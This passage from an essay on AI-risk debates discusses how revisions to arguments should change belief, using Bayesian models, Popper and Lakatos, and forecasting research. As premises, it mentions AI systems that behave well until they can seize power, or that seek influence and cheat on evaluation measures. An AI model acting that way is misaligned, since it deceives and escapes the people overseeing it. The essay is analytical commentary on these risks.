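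Misunderstanding alone is therefore unlikely to explain the dispute, at least among the people who volunteered. But 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. They might accept "AI could well destroy humanity" but reject it with "by 2100" added. To tell which version someone holds, a reader needs a date as well as a probability.

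### A disputed sentence

The central sentence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good one to test because people have accused its supporters of using it as a motte. The claim is that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" using methods and understanding remotely like today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

1. **Find the claim and the recommendation.** The sentence is the near-certainty claim, with a condition and no date. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to recommend a worldwide halt. The condition matters, because it supports halting until people understand AI much better, but not a permanent ban.
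2. **Ask Chappell's questions.** Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not be satisfied if you accepted a 10 per cent chance and then opposed the halt. Whether they need more than 10 per cent depends on what the halt would cost.
3. **Substitute the modest claim.** Change "will die" to "has a 10 per cent chance of dying". If a long halt is worth its cost only above 40 per cent, the argument fails, and near certainty (or something close to the default claim) is the operative version. If the halt is short, or if future generations count for a great deal, the argument may survive.
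4. **Look for both versions from the same speaker.** Soares has also argued that experts' disagreement about the danger is reason enough to stop, which needs only the serious-chance claim. But he did not say that this was all the book had meant, so he offered a second argument and did not retreat from the first.
5. **Number the premises.** The machine must have goals that conflict with human survival, it must be able to get its way, nobody must correct it in time, and people must die and not merely lose power. At 90 per cent each, these give 66 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, they must average nearly 99, which leaves very little room for doubt about any of them.
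6. **Check the restatement with its holders.** They would reject "superintelligence could be dangerous" as a summary, so a steelman that hedged the sentence would hide the version in use.

On this evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares are not switching between versions. They assert the bold claim and recommend a policy that may well depend on it. Other people may use the sentence differently. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* raises the concern that someone who accepts the sentence will then be expected to agree that Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem is "exactly right". That doesn't follow, since a person could accept the sentence for different reasons, such as expecting companies to race each other and ignore every warning. A supporter who quotes the sentence at rallies but tells sceptics it means only that AI might go badly is using a motte-and-bailey.

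## How much should a changed argument count against its conclusion?

A changed argument should count against its conclusion only to the extent that people are more likely to change it when the conclusion is false. In a difficult subject the effect is often small, because people also have to repair their arguments for conclusions that turn out to be true. The change should count more when the abandoned premise supported several arguments, or when the people who abandoned it would have kept the conclusion whatever happened.

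### Revision as evidence

Let *C* be the conclusion and *R* the fact that its supporters revised their argument. Bayes' theorem gives the confidence a reader should have in *C* after learning of *R*:

*P*(*C* | *R*) = *P*(*R* | *C*) × *P*(*C*) / [*P*(*R* | *C*) × *P*(*C*) + *P*(*R* | not *C*) × *P*(not *C*)]

Suppose a reader is 50 per cent confident in a conclusion, then learns that the argument for it has been revised. In a young field with little data, almost any first argument will need repair, so she might put the probability of a revision at 0.8 if the conclusion is true and 0.9 if it is false. Her confidence should then fall to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47 per cent. In a field where sound arguments usually last, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.8, and her confidence should fall to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33 per cent. Research on AI risk before 2020 seems closer to the first case, since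 nobody had a highly capable system to study.

The history of science includes true conclusions whose first arguments failed. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, but his critics rightly objected that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move them. Geologists accepted his conclusion in the 1960s because of evidence from the sea floor. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and nobody has good figures for the probabilities in the formula.

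A critic who counts revisions against a conclusion should also give some credit for their absence. If a reader sees no revision, their confidence in the conclusion should rise from 50 to 67 per cent with the first pair of numbers, and to 75 per cent with the second. But this applies only to people who would have changed their argument if an objection had succeeded. If a group never revises anything, it will keep the same argument whether it is right or wrong, so the lack of revision is not evidence either way.

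Knowing that an argument was revised is most useful to someone who can't judge the arguments directly. A reader who has already examined the assumption of a sudden jump in capability, found it doubtful and lowered her confidence in the conclusion shouldn't lower it much further when she hears that Garfinkel doubted the assumption too, because she would be counting the same weakness twice.

Ngo's 2019 warning concerned a narrower case, where the reasons change but the conclusion stays. This can be worse or better evidence for the conclusion than an ordinary revision, depending on how people decide whether to keep the conclusion. Suppose an argument fails with probability 0.4 if its conclusion is true and 0.8 if it is false. One group keeps its conclusion after every failure, so a reader who starts with 50 per cent confidence in the conclusion should again drop to 33 per cent. A second group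 keeps its conclusion only when it finds a decent replacement argument, which it does after 90 per cent of failures if the conclusion is true and 40 per cent if it is false. For this group, the chance that the reasons change and the conclusion stays is 0.36 if the conclusion is true and 0.32 if it is false, so the reader's confidence should rise slightly, to 53 per cent.

A reader needs to know whether people in the field ever give up or weaken the conclusion. Some do. Garfinkel, for example, cut his estimate of the risk roughly tenfold. But people who stop believing in a danger may also stop writing about it, which would make the remaining writers look more united than the original group was.

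### How much revision to expect

Ngo suggested that newcomers rejecting the original arguments, or founders changing their minds, would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Wei Dai replied in the comments under Ngo's post that some of this would happen even in an important field, so it should count as evidence only if there was more of it than one would expect there. He thought the changes were real but no larger than one would expect.

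Ngo answered that the expected amount of change was "not a special point". He had found more changes than he had thought there were, so he lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good" and became slightly less confident that AI safety was important.

A simple model shows that both were largely right. In the model, a field makes an average of three revisions in a decade if its conclusion is true and six if it is false. The revisions are independent, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting such events. The last column gives the confidence of a reader who starts at 50 per cent.

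| Revisions in the decade | Chance if the conclusion is true | Chance if it is false | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.4% | 4.5% | 83% |
| 3 | 22.4% | 8.9% | 72% |
| 4 | 16.8% | 13.4% | 56% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 16.1% | 39% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 16.1% | 24% |

A reader who doesn't know how many times an argument was revised, and then counts four revisions, should become slightly more confident in its conclusion. This supports Dai's view that some revision is no evidence against a field. His threshold is a little too strict, since four revisions raise confidence even though they exceed the average for a true conclusion. The neutral point, where a revision count is equally likely for a true or a false conclusion, falls between four and five in this model.

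Now take a reader who thought there had been only two revisions and was therefore 83 per cent confident. When she learns of two more, her confidence should fall to 56 per cent, even though four is below the neutral point. This was Ngo's situation. Dai had taken Ngo to mean someone who had never considered the revisions, but in his next comment he agreed that a person who finds more of them than she had believed should become less confident.

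But Ngo's adjustment doesn't automatically apply to anyone else. He described himself as a newcomer, and Dai asked what had led him to think that the arguments had changed so little. Someone who knew the field only from *Superintelligence* might have been just as surprised as Ngo, but someone who had followed the discussions since the early days, as Dai had, would already have accounted for most of the changes.

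### Losing one of several arguments

Proponents often answer the loss of an argument by pointing out that they have others. Suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, with chances of 10, 5 and 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 18.8 per cent.

If a critic refutes the first route completely, the chance is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.8 per cent.

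The worry remains, but it is only about half as large. A proponent who says "we still have the other arguments" and keeps quoting 19 per cent has therefore ignored the objection. Complete refutations are rare, however. If the critic only reduces the probability of the first route from 10 per cent to 3, the total is 12.5 per cent.

This calculation fails if the routes share a premise. For example, suppose all three require that training produces systems with goals of their own, and that the chance of this is 50 per cent. If it happens, the routes have chances of 20, 10 and 10 per cent. Each one still has the same overall chance as before, and the total barely changes:

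0.5 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90) = 17.6 per cent.

But refuting the shared premise can now lower the total far more. If the critic shows that the premise has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, the total falls to 3.5 per cent, because all three routes become less likely together. The extra routes add nothing if the shared premise makes the first route certain. If the premise had a 10 per cent chance, the total would then be 10 per cent however many other routes depended on it.

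Bostrom's treacherous turn and the faster of Christiano's two stories both require AI systems that want power and behave well until they can take it. Good evidence that training rarely produces such systems would weaken both arguments, but it would not affect the argument that people might misuse obedient AI. So listing the premises that the remaining arguments need is more informative than counting the arguments.

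Arguments can also be connected through the people who make them. If the same few researchers supplied all three estimates, and the first turns out to be much too high, a reader has some reason to lower the other two even if they share no premise with it.

### Popper and Lakatos

Philosophers of science have tried to define which revisions to a theory are legitimate. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Karl Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory with a new assumption, as long as it made the theory easier to test. He objected to ad hoc changes, which remove a conflict with the evidence without adding anything new to test.

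Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), judged a whole series of theories instead of a single change. In his account, researchers protect a hard core of claims by adjusting the assumptions around it. He called a research programme progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate failures.

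The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made the same kind of revision twice, with opposite results. He explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing another planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Both revisions passed Popper's test, because astronomers knew where to look, but only the first passed Lakatos's, because astronomers found the planet. If Le Verrier's supporters had then decided that Vulcan was invisible, that further revision would have failed Popper's test as well.

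There is a Bayesian reason to prefer revisions that make risky predictions. Suppose a theory gives an outcome a 90 per cent chance and its rival gives it 30. If the outcome occurs, the odds in the theory's favour triple. If the theory's defenders had reworded it beforehand to give the outcome only a 50 per cent chance, the odds would rise by a factor of only about 1.7, but they would also fall much less if the outcome didn't occur. In the extreme case, a deflationary revision reduces an exciting theory to something trivial, and the odds barely change whether or not the outcome occurs.

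Of the changes proponents have made, the most important to test is Christiano's replacement of the sudden jump with gradual failure. No observation had refuted the jump by 2019, so the change wasn't a rescue in Popper's sense. It also made the case easier to test. If AI grows more capable gradually and training tends to produce systems that seek influence or cheat on the measures used to judge them, people should see weaker systems do these things first. Many years of capable, widely used agents that never did so would count heavily against this version. Someone who expects a sudden jump could more easily dismiss those years by saying the jump hadn't happened yet.

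By Lakatos's standard, the change has had some success, because the Hugging Face break-in is roughly what a believer in gradual failure should have expected. But Garfinkel had expected early failures too, so the break-in favours gradual failure over sudden failure but gives little support to Christiano's pessimism. Christiano's distinctive prediction is that such failures will eventually exceed people's ability to fix them, which nobody has yet observed.

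LeCun, one of the critics, changed his examples after his claim about the moving table failed. His newer ones, such as a robot clearing a dinner table, are easy to test, so they meet Popper's standard. They do less well by Lakatos's, because a theory gets little credit for predicting what people already know, and everyone knew in 2024 that robots were bad at housework. LeCun could make a riskier claim, because he thinks machines should learn about the physical world from sources such as video. If systems trained that way became good at housework and language models did not, his revised view would have predicted something that many of his opponents don't expect.

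Neither standard sets a deadline for abandoning a position. Lakatos thought that a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, since it might recover, as long as he didn't deny its poor record. The same applies to a proponent who still expects a sudden jump and a sceptic who still expects language models to stall.

### Changing one's mind and forecasting well

The best evidence on whether good judges change their minds comes from forecasting tournaments. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 volunteers who answered some of 481 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They gave probabilities and could update them until each question closed. Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's updating habits on a random half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half.

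They scored accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.5. The table gives the score their model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is average in every other respect.

| Habit | Low (one standard deviation below average) | High (one standard deviation above) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1, score 0.39 | 2.8, score 0.33 |
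| Average size of a change | 10 points, score 0.33 | 31 points, score 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1%, score 0.35 | 37%, score 0.37 |

Atanasov and colleagues divided forecasters into four groups by the size and frequency of the changes they made to their forecasts. Those who made small, frequent changes did best. They scored 0.29, substantially better than the 0.43 scored by those who made large, infrequent changes (lower scores are better).

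People would not become more accurate simply by making smaller changes to their views. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every change 30 per cent smaller, the final forecasts got worse by up to 4 per cent. About 65 per cent of the forecasters would have done better with larger changes. Small changes went with accuracy mainly because good forecasters started closer to the truth and had less to correct. Frequent updaters were no better than others at the start but became more accurate over time.

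In an experiment within the study, the organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to roughly an hour of training on base rates and combining several sources of information. Trained forecasters were about 8 to 10 per cent more accurate, and their changes were 12 per cent smaller on average. The researchers estimated that the smaller changes accounted for 29 per cent of the benefit, with a plausible range of 9 to 55 per cent.

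These results apply only partly to arguments about AI. The median question was resolved after 81 days, so forecasters could learn from their scores, but nobody can learn to predict human extinction that way. The participants were also revising probabilities, and a person can replace an argument completely without changing the probability they assign to its conclusion. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials, where a single result can change a forecast drastically. A new AI model can sometimes have the same effect.

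Still, the study is a good reason not to treat frequent revision as a sign of incompetence. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates several times in two years, and critics mocked it for this, but good forecasters in the tournament behaved similarly. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that updating habits could help identify skilled forecasters on questions that won't resolve for a long time. They also speculate that frequent, small revisions may be a healthy sign in a scientific community. They didn't test either idea on anything like AI risk.

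### How audiences judge a change of mind

Audiences judge changes of mind more harshly than the tournament results suggest they should. Fritz's *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* describes a 1979 study in which psychology students read the answers a stranger had given to the same survey on two occasions. If the answers had changed, the students judged the stranger weaker, less reliable and a worse leader.

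Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) tested whether leaders who change their position are judged more harshly if the original position was a moral one. Their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*, reports 15 online experiments with 5,552 Americans. Participants read about a political or business leader who took a position and later reversed it. The leader had first given either a moral reason or a practical one, such as the good of the economy. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one experiment with nearly 800 people, in which a member of Congress changed position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage.

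The leaders who had started with a moral reason seemed more hypocritical in all 15 experiments, and Fritz reports that the difference was statistically significant in 11. They also seemed significantly less effective in five of the 15, and received significantly less support in three of the five experiments that measured support. Fradera calls the effect modest.

Kreps and her colleagues found that almost nothing stopped participants from seeing a leader who changed position as hypocritical. The impression persisted when the leader appealed to the same moral value before and after the change, and even among participants who agreed with the new position. When the leader cited a transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, participants thought the leader more courageous but no less hypocritical. Adams, writing for Kreps's university, reports that the researchers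 called this a "glimmer of hope".

AI campaigners often present their case in moral terms, so they can probably expect some of the same treatment. But the experiments compared two kinds of people who had reversed their position, so they don't show how an audience reacts when someone keeps the position and replaces the reason, which is the usual complaint about AI risk arguments. Fritz also objects that the participants read a few sentences about a stranger, without the tone of voice and record of behaviour that people normally use to tell sincerity from pandering. Readers who have followed a researcher for ten years have much more evidence.

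Even so, the experiments show that an impression of hypocrisy is poor evidence of dishonesty, since participants formed it about leaders who gave good reasons for views the participants shared. They also suggest why some people revise their views silently. Fritz points out that leaders who fear a backlash may publicly keep a position they no longer believe. If AI researchers do the same, readers see only some of the changes, and the people who announce theirs look worse than colleagues who say nothing.

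### Making a useful revision

A reader who wants to apply any of this needs certain facts, and the person making the revision is usually the only one who can supply them. An announcement should therefore answer four questions:

- **What did you drop?** Quote the old claim next to the new one. Otherwise readers can't tell a correction from a clarification.
- **When did you drop it?** The date shows whether the change came before or after the evidence that seems to require it, and whether a critic was attacking your current view at the time.
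- **Why?** A new observation, an error in the old reasoning and a better way to put the same idea should affect a reader's confidence very differently.
- **What else depended on it?** The sudden jump supported three other steps in Bostrom's argument, so someone who gives it up has to reconsider all of them.

For example, a proponent might write: "In 2014 I argued that AI capability would probably jump. I have thought this unlikely since 2019, because progress has been fairly steady. I had also used the jump to argue that we would get only one chance, and I now put the risk at 5 per cent instead of 15." A critic can tell from these three sentences which claims are still open to attack.

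Carlsmith only partly met this standard in his 2022 note, because he gave a new overall estimate without saying which premises had changed. Garfinkel came closer in his interview, where he discussed both the arguments he had dropped and what still followed without them.

A person who says that only the emphasis has changed should cite an early text that contains the supposedly new argument, as Dai did for Yudkowsky's early proposals. Without such a text, it is hard to tell whether the person remembers the earlier argument accurately or misremembers it as matching the current one.

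It also helps to say in advance how firmly one holds a claim and what would change one's mind. According to advice from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people who contradict themselves seem less hypocritical when the contradiction is less surprising. An honest statement of confidence can therefore protect one's reputation, but more importantly, it lets readers work out how much a later change should affect their own views.

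Nobody can announce every small change of opinion. The duty to announce one is strongest when other people have relied on the original claim, for instance by choosing a career, giving money or supporting a law because of it. An organisation that raised funds by arguing that AI capabilities would jump suddenly should tell its donors when it stops believing this, while a researcher who once mentioned the idea in conversation has very little duty to tell the public.

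### What critics should do in return

Once a proponent has announced a revision, a critic who wants to refute the conclusion has to answer the current version of the argument. A critic writing in 2026 against the sudden jump still answers Yudkowsky and others at MIRI who expect one, but not Christiano, who rejected that picture in 2019. Critics should therefore name the person whose view they are attacking and give the date of any text they quote.

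Critics can still cite the old version of an argument, because it is relevant to the proponent's reliability and may explain why a policy or institution exists. Marcus was entitled to remind readers of Kokotajlo's earlier dates. But pointing out that Kokotajlo expected 2027 and now expects 2030 only describes his record as a forecaster, and doesn't show that 2030 is wrong.

If the proponent didn't announce the revision, much of the burden moves to them. Critics can't be expected to answer an argument that exists only in conversations or private documents, and they can fairly attack the latest published text. Once someone shows them the newer version, they should either address it or limit their claim to the old one. Barnett did something similar in his dispute with MIRI when he told readers that his later claim differed from his first.

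If a critic raises a good objection and the proponent accepts it, the critic can fairly say that the original argument was wrong and that the conclusion has lost some support. But he can't fairly treat the concession as proof of bad faith, because he would have made the same accusation if she had refused to change anything. When a sceptic's own prediction fails, he should give his readers the same four answers, including what else he had inferred from the mistaken assumption behind it.
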